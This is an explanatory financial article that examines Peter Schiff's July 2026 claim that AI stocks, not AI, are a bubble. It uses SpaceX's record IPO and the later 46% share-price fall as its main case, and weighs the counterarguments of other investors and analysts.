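# Peter Schiff's claim that AI stocks, not AI, are the bubble, and SpaceX's 46% fall in July 2026

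## SpaceX's stock-market listing and its fall from $225 to $120

On 20 July 2026 the investor and commentator Peter Schiff wrote on the social network X that AI was not a bubble but "AI stocks" were, and that this bubble had probably already burst. His example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, which had joined the Nasdaq on 12 June after the largest stock-market listing on record. The shares rose from $135 to a high of $225.64 in three trading days. They then fell, with a pause around the turn of the month, and were at $121 when Schiff wrote, more than 46% below the high. Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says AI Stock Bubble Has Popped Amid SPCX's Decline* reported that they closed that day just under $120. Kimi K3, a low-cost model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had prompted Schiff's posts, and IBTimes UK used his remark as a headline the next day in *AI Isn't a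 Bubble, AI Stocks Are* (2026).

AI stocks are the shares of listed companies whose price depends heavily on expected income from AI: chipmakers, cloud companies, developers of AI models, and SpaceX. A bubble is a period in which prices are far higher than the assets' future income can justify, and later fall steeply. A steep fall alone does not show that there was a bubble, because the earlier price may have been reasonable at the time. The price may also still be too high after the fall.

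### The listing

On 11 June SpaceX priced 555.6 million shares at $135 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The previous IPO record was the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. The banks that ran SpaceX's sale also used an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, which raised the total to $85.7 billion.

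Market value is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including shares that owners are not yet allowed to sell. Reuters' *SpaceX vaults past Amazon's market value as options listing fuels surge* (2026) put SpaceX's market value at about $2.655 trillion when the shares closed at $201.80 on 16 June, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. Each one-dollar change in the share price therefore changes SpaceX's market value by about $13 billion.

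SpaceX's float, the shares that investors could trade, was under 5% of the total, according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity*. Most of the rest belonged to Musk, or to employees and early investors under a lock-up, an agreement that bars them from selling for a set time after an IPO. The first of them could not sell until August. So trades in the float set the whole company's value on paper.

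In early June, before the fall, analysts at the research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the IPO price implied, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). They used a discounted cash flow model, which adds up the cash a company is expected to produce in future years, reducing each sum to account for the wait and the risk. At $121 a share, SpaceX had a market value of about $1.6 trillion, still about twice Morningstar's figure. The $780 billion figure is a single estimate for a company with little profit history, and Morningstar's analysts described the uncertainty as "very high".

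### What SpaceX sells, and why investors treat it as an AI stock

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its oldest business is launching spacecraft for satellite operators, NASA, the US Department of Defense and other customers. On the morning of the listing, it flew its Falcon 9 rocket for the 650th time. SpaceX also sells broadband internet through its own Starlink satellites. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which runs the chatbot Grok and the social network X. SpaceX also rents out computing capacity in its data centres, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Together, these businesses brought in $18.7 billion in 2025 and made a net loss of $4.9 billion.

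People who bought the shares in June were paying mostly for what SpaceX might do later, which by its own account is chiefly AI. The company told investors that its industries offered a market opportunity of more than $28 trillion. CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading* cited an analyst at the broker Exness who attributed 90% of that sum to xAI. The $28 trillion is good evidence of what the company was offering shareholders, but not of its future sales, because it is SpaceX's estimate of whole markets, of which it would have to win a share from others. Fortune (2026) read the first day's rise the same way, as a bet that AI would be an enormous market and that Musk would capture more of it than Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and other rivals.

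SpaceX's plans for the money also point in that direction. It said in its filing that it wanted to expand its data centres on the ground, develop its own AI chips and put data centres into orbit, as well as build more rockets and satellites. On 16 June it agreed to pay $60 billion in its own shares for Anysphere, the developer of the AI coding assistant Cursor (Mealha, 2026, *SpaceX overtakes Amazon to become the world's fifth most valuable company*).

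Even SpaceX's rocket business now depends on AI. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expect Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing, to launch 3,543 times in 2031, with about nine in ten of those flights serving the orbital data centres. Most of those launches would not happen if the data centres were not built. Redmond (2026), in *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*, reported the forecast the day after SpaceX had to abort a Starship launch because some engines did not start.

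Investors took the listing as a test of their appetite for AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026), it brought relief to a stock market that had risen all year on optimism about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, had both filed to go public too.

SpaceX is only partly an AI stock, though. On 16 June its shares rose 4.8% while an index of chipmakers fell 3%, so a shared change in sentiment about AI probably doesn't explain both moves. Its price also responds to rocket tests and to Musk's actions.

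### The price from 12 June to 31 July

The shares peaked on the third day of trading. Options on the shares had just become available. These contracts give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a stated date, and Reuters' market sources thought heavy buying of them had helped lift the price. Selling erased most of the gain the same afternoon.

The first large drop came on Monday 22 June. The shares fell 16% that day after SpaceX announced its first sale of investment-grade bonds, bringing their loss over three trading days to 23%, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Falls for Third Day, Erases $600 Billion in Market Value* (2026). The next morning they dipped to about $147, below the price of the first trade, according to Tangermann's *SpaceX Stock Has Officially Fallen Below Its Opening Price* (2026).

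The shares then partly recovered, reaching $162 on 2 July according to Tolomia (2026), in *SpaceX stock is sinking toward its IPO price*. In the second week of July SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, and funds that copy the index had to buy its shares. The price still fell, as Financial News' *SpaceX Falls Below Its $150 Opening Price One Month After Listing* (2026) reported. A week later the shares slipped below the IPO price of $135 during the day but closed a few cents above it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026). They closed below it the next day.

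By 27 July the shares had fallen on 13 of 16 trading days, according to Quartz (2026), and they ended the month at a record low. In *Elon Musk's fortune slumps to pre-SpaceX IPO levels after rout*, Maloney (2026) compares that low with the shares' highest close.

| Date (2026) | Price | What it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135.00 | IPO price | Bloomberg Law |
| 12 June | $150.00 | First trade | CBS News |
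| 12 June | $160.95 | Close of the first day | CBS News |
| 16 June | $225.64 | Highest price at any moment (intraday high) | Reuters |
| 16 June | $201.80 | Highest close | Reuters |
| 22 June | $154.60 | Close | Bloomberg Law |
| 8 July | $148.26 | Close, in the week SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 | Financial News |
| 15 July | $132.28 | Low on the first day of trades below the IPO price; close $135.27 | Reuters |
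| 16 July | $131.11 | First close below the IPO price | Redmond |
| 20 July | Just under $120 | Close on the day of Schiff's posts | Benzinga |
| 27 July | $113.50 | Close | Quartz |
| 31 July | $108.37 | Record low | Maloney |

Axios reported that SpaceX lost a record $772.8 billion of market value "between June and July". That appears to be the loss from the end of June to the end of July, not the whole fall from the peak. It comes to about $59 for each of the 13.2 billion shares, and adding that to the 31 July closing price gives about $167, close to the share price around the end of June. From the highest close, on 16 June, to 31 July, the loss was about $1.2 trillion.

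### What the 46% measures, and who lost

Schiff's figure is correct. The distance from $225.64 to $121 is $104.64, which is 46.4% of $225.64. But $225.64 was the price at one moment in a frantic session, and that day's trading ended almost $24 lower. Market reports more often measure from closing prices, and against the highest close of $201.80 the fall to $121 was 40%. Against the IPO price it was about 10%. (Schiff put this last number at almost 11%, a difference that rounding in the $121 would explain.)

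By 31 July the shares had also fallen 46% from their highest close, the figure in Maloney's report, and 52% from their intraday high. Coverage from 20 July and 1 August therefore gives the same 46% fall, but with different starting and ending prices.

Each starting price also belongs to a different group of buyers, whose losses, if they held on, were as follows.

| Price paid | Who paid it | Change to $121 (20 July) | Change to $108.37 (31 July) |
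|---|---|---|---|
| $135.00 | Buyers in the IPO | −10% | −20% |
| $150.00 | Buyers at the first trade | −19% | −28% |
| About $155 | Funds that copy the Nasdaq-100, in July | −22% | −30% |
| $160.95 | Buyers at the first day's close | −25% | −33% |
| $201.80 | Buyers at the close on 16 June | −40% | −46% |
| $225.64 | Buyers at the high on 16 June | −46% | −52% |

The price the index funds paid is inferred from Reuters' report on 15 July that SpaceX's shares had fallen about 13% since the company joined the index. Individual funds will have paid somewhat more or less.

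Investors who bought in the IPO lost the least. They bought about 640 million shares, so a fall of $14 a share left them with a combined paper loss of roughly $9 billion, though those who sold in June made a profit. A loss of this size is not unusual for a new listing. Truist, a bank, looked at 30 sizable technology IPOs and found that more than half had lost money for their buyers a year after trading began, CBS News reported. Measured against the IPO price, SpaceX's performance as of 20 July looked like an ordinary disappointment, so Schiff's case has to rest on the prices investors paid after the IPO.

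Many small investors paid those later prices. Individuals received about 20% of the shares in the IPO, far more than usual, according to The Nightly's *Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX gain almost 20 per cent*. They had ordered more than $100 billion of stock and received around $15 billion. Anyone who missed out and bought on the exchange in the first week and a half paid at least $147, the low of 23 June.

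The number of people who bought near the top is harder to estimate. Reuters put the value of SpaceX shares traded on 16 June at $61 billion. At an average price of around $210, that would be about 290 million shares, close to half the float. But short-term traders buy and sell the same shares repeatedly, so the number of holders left with a loss of 40% or more must be smaller than the turnover suggests.

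The fall did not reduce the $85.7 billion SpaceX had raised, but a lower share price makes selling more stock, or buying things with stock, more expensive for the existing owners. Most of the lost market value had belonged to people who had held their shares since before the listing and had not paid June's prices. Musk, who owns about 42% of the company, is the extreme case. The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Musk's fortune at $1.33 trillion on 16 June and $684 billion by the end of July, which was less than before the IPO. Tesla's shares also contributed to the decline.

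## Schiff's case: AI is real, its stocks are overpriced

Peter Schiff is an American stockbroker, author and podcast host who has warned of financial crises for about twenty years. In 1996 he and a partner bought an inactive brokerage and renamed it Euro Pacific Capital. His father introduced him to the Austrian School of economics, whose followers blame central banks for booms and busts. They argue that when a central bank holds interest rates too low, businesses start projects that are profitable only while credit is cheap, and these fail when rates rise. Schiff has long used this theory to explain house and share prices, and he now applies it to AI.

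Outlets disagree about Schiff's job. CoinDesk's *I May Have Influenced More People To Buy Bitcoin* introduced him as chief economist of Euro Pacific Asset Management, an investment adviser, and founder of SchiffGold, a precious metals dealer. IBTimes UK came closest to this by calling him the chief economist of Europac. Benzinga called him a co-founder of Echelon Wealth Partners, a Canadian company, which is true but is not a current post. Ehsan, in *The $1 Trillion AI CapEx Bubble Is Hiding a Massive Capital Misallocation*, called him the chief of Euro Pacific Capital, but Schiff has sold that firm, which is now called Alliance Global Partners.

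Schiff has a financial interest in the argument because his company, SchiffGold, sells gold, and investors who give up on AI stocks are possible customers. He tells his listeners to keep buying gold, and he was promoting a new digital token backed by gold when CoinDesk interviewed him. A company with a copper and gold mine sponsored his June episode about SpaceX. He may well sell gold because he believes what he says about it, and his financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his figures.

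### What Schiff said, November 2025 to July 2026

In November 2025 AI was a side topic for Schiff, who was mostly talking about the falling price of Bitcoin. In *The Fed's Forever Blowing Bubbles* (2025), an episode of The Peter Schiff Show that runs more than an hour, he discussed AI for about three minutes, as one of the sectors to which the trouble in crypto might spread. Four days later, in the Schwab Network interview *Peter Schiff on Market Overtime* (2025), he said there was both a crypto bubble and an AI bubble.

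Schiff made most of this case in late May 2026, in The Peter Schiff Show's *The Debt, the AI Bubble, and Strategy's Liquidity Crisis… It's All Connected*. He compared AI companies with the internet companies of the late 1990s. He argued that the technology was real but the stocks were wildly overvalued, and that most of them would go to zero when rising interest rates burst the bubble.

Schiff used SpaceX's listing in June as an example. The notes to The Peter Schiff Show's *A Complete Meltdown Is Coming* open with the claim that "this is the peak of the bubble". Schiff pointed out that SpaceX was losing money and that its shares traded at 100 times revenue. That multiple is about right, since the company was worth 96 times its 2025 revenue at the IPO price and about 114 times at the first day's close. He also compared Musk with John D. Rockefeller, who earned the equivalent of $2 billion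 a year from Standard Oil, while Musk had become a trillionaire with almost no income. The comparison shows how much of Musk's fortune depends on the share price, but it doesn't show that the price was wrong.

When SpaceX's shares fell 16% on 22 June, Schiff mocked Musk for losing about $150 billion on paper, more than Warren Buffett's fortune, according to Sri (2026), in *SPCX Stock Slips Overnight*. Benzinga's *Trump Media's 96% Stock Collapse Is A 'Harbinger Of What's To Come'* reported that on 9 July he took the 96% fall in the shares of Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, as a sign of what awaited other overpriced assets. Trump Media is a poor comparison for SpaceX, whose 2025 revenue was about 5,000 times what Truth Social earned from advertising.

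On 13 July, with SpaceX trading under $137, Schiff asked on X whether "the bloom is coming off the AI rose". He added that if the AI boom slowed, inflation, rising interest rates and war would drag down an overpriced US stock market (Benzinga, *Peter Schiff Says SPCX's Decline Could Spell the End of AI Boom*). Three days later, the shares closed below the IPO price for the first time. Schiff wrote that SpaceX was "coming back down to earth" and warned that many more shares would come onto the market when the lock-ups ended (Webull, *SpaceX Is 'Coming Back Down to Earth,' Peter Schiff Warns*). By the end of that week, he was saying that the AI bubble was "deflating" (The Peter Schiff Show, *The Fed Admitted It. The Treasury Blew It. The CPI Lied*), and on Monday 20 July he said it had "likely already popped".

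In a later July episode of The Peter Schiff Show, Schiff added that the AI trade had "cracked", citing a 10% fall in Alphabet's shares and a 41% fall in Oracle's since January. He also described a second, "far bigger" bubble in the US economy as a whole, which he said a debt crisis in Japan would burst.

In his last post, on 28 July, Schiff wrote, "It looks like the SpaceX IPO marked the peak of the AI bubble," according to Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says the AI Bubble Has 'a Lot More Air'* (2026). He still called AI real, but expected a "lot more air" to leave the AI stocks he considered overhyped. He put SpaceX more than 20% below its IPO price and 52% below its high. Both figures imply a share price of about $108, but the shares had closed at $113.50 the day before and traded at $114.86 that night, so Schiff either wrote during a brief dip or overstated the fall.

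Schiff grew more certain through July as the price dropped. He posed a question at $137 and had nearly answered it by $121, though the fall alone could not settle it. His June remark deserves more credit because he called the peak within days of the actual high, while buyers were still celebrating.

### The argument in six steps

Schiff has not set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from his posts, the podcast's notes and his quoted remarks, it has six steps:

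1. A technology can be useful without making money for the companies that sell it. (Argued, from history.)
2. AI companies are spending close to a trillion dollars a year on equipment that soon becomes obsolete. (Argued, with figures.)
3. This spending turns companies that used to generate cash into borrowers. (Argued, with examples.)
4. Cheap Chinese models push down the prices that American AI companies can charge. (Asserted.)
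5. Rising interest rates will end the boom. (Schiff argues that rates will rise, and asserts that this will end the boom.)
6. Most AI stocks will then go to zero. (Asserted.)

**Useful but unprofitable.** Schiff points to the dot-com crash, when he argues the early favourites went bankrupt and took their suppliers down with them. Suppliers face this risk if their customers pay with investors' money, because orders stop when that funding stops. The Swiss investor Marc Faber made a similar point in June about railways, canals and cars, whose builders mostly lost money, according to Pod Street Week (2026). These cases show that a useful technology can ruin its investors, but not that AI will. The biggest buyers of AI equipment include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which make large profits from other businesses.

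In May Schiff put capital spending on AI, which covers lasting equipment such as data centres and chips, at about $1 trillion a year. By late July he put it at roughly $750 billion. The lower figure has better support. Ehsan reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together spent $111 billion in one quarter, and that Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. At that pace the four would spend about $580 billion a year, so Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and everyone else would have to spend more than $400 billion for the total to reach $1 trillion.

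How long the equipment lasts matters more than the exact total. Schiff told listeners that it "is going to be obsolete 5 or 6 years, maybe, maybe quicker". Microsoft was spending about $124 billion a year. If everything it buys lasts five or six years, each year's purchases must bring in $21 billion to $25 billion annually, after running costs, to recover their cost. After five or six years of such spending, the company would need the full $124 billion every year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put its AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. Microsoft's spending could pay off if that revenue kept growing at close to the same rate for two or three more years, but would probably lose money if growth soon stopped. This calculation overstates how much AI revenue Microsoft needs, because buildings and power connections outlast chips and some of the spending is not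 for AI.

Schiff also said that companies paid for the equipment by laying people off and by not investing in factories. This is a complaint about the AI boom itself, and his podcast's notes use the phrase "AI CapEx bubble", so the slogan from 20 July is milder than his full view. When Schiff says that AI is not a bubble, he means that the technology works, not that companies are right to spend so much on it.

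There is good but limited evidence that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) are moving from cash to debt. Ehsan reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, had dropped to $1.2 billion over twelve months. Pueyo reported in *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* that Google had spent more cash than it earned for the first time in its history, but judged that the hyperscalers still had plenty of room to borrow.

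Schiff went much further in mid-July, predicting in The Peter Schiff Show's *The AI Cash Cows Just Became Cash Vacuums… This Breaks the Bond Market* that the borrowing would break the bond market. His own numbers make that doubtful. In May he had said that the US government had to refinance $13 trillion of debt within the year and borrow $3 trillion more. The notes put the total at "nearly $20 trillion", but it is $16 trillion. Even $1 trillion of AI spending would be a sixteenth of that, and companies pay for much of their AI spending out of income.

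**Chinese competition.** Schiff wrote on 20 July that Kimi K3 was letting more air out of the bubble, but didn't explain why. The point was new to his case, as the notes to his earlier episodes on AI and SpaceX, from May to mid-July, contain nothing about Chinese models. Competition from these models could support his case, because falling prices can leave the sellers of a useful technology without profits.

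Higher interest rates hurt AI stocks by making borrowing more expensive and reducing what distant profits are worth today. A profit of $100 due in twenty years is worth $37.69 now at an interest rate of 5%, and $31.18 at 6%, or about 17% less. A large rise in rates would therefore seriously hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, like SpaceX.

But rates had barely moved when AI stocks started to fall. The yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from just above 5% in late May to 5.16% in late July, a 20-year high. That change takes only about 3% off the value of the same $100. The AI boom also grew while yields were well above those of the 2010s, so it does not obviously depend on cheap credit. Schiff would answer that real rates, meaning rates after inflation, are what matter. With inflation at 3.5% and the 10-year yield near 4.6%, the real rate was only about 1.1%. By that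 measure credit was still cheap in July, so rising rates can hardly have popped the bubble yet.

**Most stocks go to zero.** The earlier steps do not support this claim, because a badly overpriced stock can still be worth something. Whitney Tilson, a former hedge fund manager quoted by Benzinga, thought in July that SpaceX was "nearly 10 times overvalued", which implies about $12 a share. Morningstar's $780 billion estimate implies about $59. A share goes to zero only if the company fails and its creditors take everything, which is hard to imagine for Microsoft or Alphabet. Schiff may have meant smaller, more indebted companies, but he did not name them.

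Schiff never estimates what AI stocks are worth, which is the largest gap in his case. To show that they are in a bubble, he would need to estimate the companies' future income. The multiple of 100 times revenue shows only that buyers expected enormous growth.

### What Schiff predicted

Four of his statements are definite enough to compare with later prices, but each leaves something open.

| Forecast | Date (2026) | What would count against it | What Schiff left open |
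|---|---|---|---|
| The bubble in AI stocks "has likely already popped" | 20 July | AI stocks as a group rise above their earlier highs | Which stocks, and how long to wait |
| The SpaceX IPO marked the peak | 28 July; similar claim in June | AI stocks as a group set new highs after mid-June | Whether the peak is a day or a period of weeks |
| A "lot more air" will come out of AI stocks | 28 July | Prices hold or rise from late July; for SpaceX, from about $116 | How far they fall, and by when |
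| Most of the stocks go to zero when rising rates prick the bubble | Late May | Rates rise a lot and most of the companies keep valuable shares | How high rates must go, which stocks, and any date |

SpaceX's price alone can't settle the first two, because they concern AI stocks in general. On the timing of the peak, Schiff was at best roughly right. The Nasdaq index set its record at the beginning of June, about a week before the listing, and most of the seven largest American technology companies peaked in late May or early June, according to UnHerd (2026). New highs later in the year would refute him much more clearly than a two-week difference.

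"Popped" and "more air" are consistent only if "popped" means that prices have peaked and have further to fall. The forecast that most stocks will go to zero is the hardest to test because it has no deadline, so Schiff can always say that it hasn't come true yet.

### The broken-clock objection

Many people dismiss Schiff because he has been predicting disaster for so long. In October 2025 he told viewers of Threadguy Live to bet against Bitcoin and buy gold. When he returned in April 2026 for the episode *Peter Schiff on Gold's Future, Bitcoin Crashing, & Iran War*, the host congratulated him on the most profitable advice any guest had given on the show. Schiff replied that he had probably made the same call before, and "that may be one of the times it worked". The host brought up the saying that a broken clock is right twice a day.

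Schiff's best-known successful prediction is the US housing crash. In a Fox News debate on 31 December 2006, he said that property prices would "come crashing back down to Earth" in 2007. Prices had already peaked about a year earlier, but most of the fall and the financial crisis were still to come. His book *Crash Proof* appeared in February 2007, and that December he forecast "a huge crisis" for 2008. After the crisis, a compilation of his television appearances called "Peter Schiff was right" became popular on YouTube.

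His investment advice from the same period did much worse. Schiff expected the dollar to collapse, and his firm told clients to invest in foreign stocks. In 2008 foreign stocks fell too, and the dollar rose against most currencies, which made the losses larger. Michael Shedlock, an investment adviser and blogger, wrote in January 2009 that many people who said they had invested with Schiff were down 40% to 70%. Schiff objected that it was unfair to judge a strategy right after a big fall, by the clients who had joined at the top. That is a reasonable point about long-term returns, but his strategy still failed to profit from the crash he had predicted.

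Several of Schiff's later warnings were wrong. In September 2009 he called that year's rise in share prices a "rally in a bear market", but US stocks rose for most of the next decade. That December he said he knew inflation would get worse in 2010 and that a currency crisis would send consumer prices "absolutely ballistic". Inflation stayed low for years, as the economist Paul Krugman pointed out to him more than once. In 2014 Schiff said the US central bank was very unlikely to raise interest rates and that even a small increase would cause a recession. It began raising them in December 2015, and no recession followed until the pandemic in 2020.

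Schiff's gold forecast also shows why dates matter. In September 2009, with gold under $1,000 an ounce, he said it would go above $5,000. He was right, but it took more than sixteen years. By early 2026 gold had been as high as about $5,600.

Schiff's November 2025 warnings about AI stocks were early too. By late May 2026, Alphabet's shares had risen 22% since January, Amazon's 21%, and those of the memory-chip maker Micron 225%, by Ehsan's figures. Microsoft's had fallen 10% and Meta's 2.3%.

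Schiff has warned of crashes so often that a new warning, by itself, should change the odds of one only a little. Suppose a crash comes in one year out of ten. If a forecaster warns of a crash in nine years out of ten, regardless of what is about to happen, the chance of a crash after a warning is still 10%. If the forecaster instead warns before every crash but in only half of the other years, a warning raises the chance to about 18%.

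Schiff's forecasting record matters much less for arguments that others can check, such as the fall in Amazon's free cash flow or the risk that chips become obsolete before they pay for themselves. It matters most for his predictions that rising interest rates will end the boom and that most of the stocks will go to zero, which rest largely on his judgment. His forecasts have failed most often on inflation and interest rates.

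## Two opposite objections: the stocks are fairly priced, or the AI boom itself is unsound

Some investors agree with Schiff that AI is not a bubble but argue that AI stocks are not one either, because the companies' profits are large and growing. Others agree with him that the stocks are overpriced but argue that the spending on data centres, or even the demand for AI, is just as inflated.

### The case for the shares

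The case for AI stocks begins with profits. In Interactive Brokers' *Can AI Avoid a Dot-Com Déjà Vu?* (December 2025), Mark Marex, a researcher at the stock exchange company Nasdaq, discussed how the Nasdaq-100 differed from its 1999 version, in the last full year before the dot-com crash. The recent profit figures cover Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and the chipmaker Broadcom.

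| Measure | Dot-com years | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly net profit of the largest companies | $27 billion (ten companies), or $52 billion after inflation | About $630 billion (eight companies) |
| Average profit margin | 14.6% | 31% |
| Nasdaq-100 companies making a loss | More than 20 | 1 |
| Nasdaq-100 share prices as a multiple of yearly profits | Above 100, and near 200 on some days | Low to mid 30s |
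| Rise in the market during the boom | 718% after Netscape's listing | 115% after ChatGPT's launch |

The ten largest companies were profitable in 1999 too, but the Nasdaq index still lost almost 80% of its value by October 2002. The fourth row is better evidence than profits alone because it shows the price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio, which is how much investors paid for each dollar of annual profit. In the dot-com years, the ratio was above 150 for Cisco, which makes network equipment, and around 2,000 for Yahoo. Among the largest companies of 2025, Marex considered only Tesla's ratio extreme, at 200 to 300.

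Nasdaq earns fees from funds that track the index, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Marex acknowledged that parts of the AI business looked like a bubble, especially among private companies. SpaceX was still private at the time and losing money, so its shareholders can take little reassurance from the comparison.

Nvidia's latest results strengthen the case for the large, profitable companies. On 17 November 2026 the chipmaker reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Revenue was $57.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to NVIDIA's results for that quarter, and $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It doubled in a year and grew 20% in the three months after Schiff wrote that the bubble had probably popped. In those three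 months Nvidia earned more than the ten largest Nasdaq companies did in all of 1999, even after adjusting for inflation.

Val Zlatev, a partner at the technology hedge fund Analog Century Capital, defended Nvidia's share price in a June debate that the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *AI资本支出热潮引发华尔街激辩* (2026). He said Nvidia traded at 15 times the profit analysts expected for 2027, while Cisco had traded at 160 times in 1999. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because using a growing company's future profit lowers its ratio. Half a year earlier, Marex had put Nvidia's ratio at 30 to 40, which is still only about a quarter of Cisco's.

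Zlatev also pointed out that the price of renting AI computing capacity at short notice had risen 40% to 50% since January, and that rents for old chips were rising too. If AI companies had already built too many data centres, the oldest chips should have been the first to go unrented. After the dot-com crash, 95% to 97% of the new fibre-optic capacity lay unused, according to Marex.

AI developers are also selling much more. Forecasters with the best records on world events had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue, or run rate (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve), by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, checked 18 months of predictions and found that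 almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated AI progress. He had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI is mostly hype. It is weaker evidence about share prices, because they already reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been more optimistic than the forecasters. Todd himself was more optimistic about revenue, predicting $225 billion for the leading AI developers by the end of the year, and he now thinks that may be too high.

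The best-known defence of SpaceX came from Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst who recommends the shares. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) reports that in late July he argued investors had become gloomier than the facts justified, because the company's fundamentals were "largely unchanged". He thought no rival could match SpaceX's combination of businesses. The company had not lost half its earning power in six weeks, and the revenue it reported on 4 August was higher than analysts had expected.

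Jonas's argument also works against the June price. If the business barely changed between 11 June and 31 July, its value should barely have changed either. But the shares went from $135 to $225 and then to $108, so at most one of those prices can have been right. Jonas gives a good reason to doubt that the business caused the fall, but no reason to think the higher price was correct.

### Whether the profits will last

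A low P/E ratio is reassuring only if the profits continue. If Nvidia's 2027 profit came to half of what analysts expected, shares priced at 15 times forecast profit would have cost 30 times actual profit.

Some analysts therefore look for the bubble in profits. Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, wrote on 3 August that technology stocks did not appear to be in a valuation bubble but that "there may be an earnings bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). Peter Berezin of BCA Research had been arguing the same for months. He compared AI with banks before 2008, whose shares looked cheap only because their profits were temporarily high.

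Some of the recent profits did not come from selling anything. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in other companies, including AI developers, and accounting rules require them to report increases in the value of these stakes as income. In the first quarter of 2026, the three reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal business, mostly from such increases. This raised the total profits of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by about 12%, according to an analysis by Baolian Wang quoted in *Portents Of Doom* (dshr, 2026). If the AI developers' valuations fell, the same rules would require the three companies to report losses on those stakes.

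Operating profit, which excludes these gains, gives a mixed picture. Alphabet's grew 30% in the first half of 2026, twice as fast as in 2025, according to figures in Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. Meta's grew only 10%, down from 20%, although its revenue growth had risen to 30%. Meta's costs were growing faster than its sales, as you would expect in an earnings bubble, but Alphabet's were not.

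### Jim Chanos: the bubble is in the spending

Jim Chanos is a short seller best known for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so he gains if investors come to agree with him. Like Schiff, he accepts that AI may transform the economy. Hopkins quotes him in *The Magic Is Going To Come From What The Chips Produce Ultimately* as saying that the money will come from what the chips produce, "not where they reside". Chanos sees the bubble in the spending on data centres and in the profits this spending creates for suppliers.

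His favourite comparison is with the telecom companies of the 1990s. New local phone companies and the builders of fibre-optic networks spent about $100 billion between 1998 and 2002, and Chanos says that a single technology company now spends more than that in one year. The figures come from 张 (Zhang)'s account of his July podcast interview, *上游订单爆表、下游不计代价！“大空头”查诺斯：AI这笔账为什么算不过来*. Inflation weakens the comparison, because $100 billion then is about $190 billion now by the adjustment used for the 1999 profits above. The old figure also leaves out the established phone companies. It is still remarkable that Alphabet alone plans to spend roughly as much in 2026 as those two groups of companies spent in five years.

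Chanos's main argument is about when companies record revenue and costs. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that it expects to last five years. The chipmaker records $10 billion of revenue at once, while the buyer records a cost of only $2 billion a year. In the first year, their combined profits are $8 billion higher than if the buyer had recorded the whole cost immediately. If the buyer orders nothing the next year, the chipmaker loses that revenue, but the buyer still has four more years of costs to record.

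The profits of S&P 500 companies rose 30% between 1998 and 2000 and then fell 40% in twelve months, although the recession was mild. Chanos blames the fall on companies that discovered they had ordered about 10,000 routers when they needed 2,000, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). He says Nvidia's earnings come from the same kind of boom.

The costs can take even longer to appear today. A company does not start depreciating a chip until it puts the chip to use, which Chanos estimates can take 18 months. The cost of a chip with an official life of five or six years is then spread over six and a half to seven and a half, while newer models are already making the chip less valuable. Zlatev agreed with Chanos about the mismatch in timing and thought that a chip stays useful for about six years, a stricter assumption than the ten years Chanos allows in his own models. Chanos says that most data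 centres still don't pay even over ten years.

Chanos judges the cloud companies by the profit they earn on each additional dollar invested. He says this return fell from about 40% to 20% in eighteen months and is heading for 10%, according to Pod Street Week (2026). By September he was predicting that even the best placed of these companies would earn less on new investment than their cost of capital by mid-2027, according to 龙 (Long), in *“AI空头”思考*. This forecast is easier to test than any of Schiff's because it has a date.

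Chanos and Zlatev disagree about how long high rents will last. Zlatev takes the rising rents as proof of demand. Chanos answers that companies are using today's rents, on leases of a year or two, to justify buildings meant to last twenty years. Both can be right, since there may be a real shortage in 2026 and a glut in 2029. Railways and oil frackers, two of Chanos's other examples, also expanded when prices were high and suffered when the new capacity arrived.

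Zlatev expects demand for computing to keep growing exponentially as long as more computing makes better models. He thinks the world will eventually need a terawatt of computing capacity. The large technology companies are currently spending $750 billion, which buys about 15 gigawatts. At that price, a terawatt would cost $50 trillion, more than one and a half times US annual GDP. For anyone to afford that, costs would have to fall far or AI would have to earn much more than it does now.

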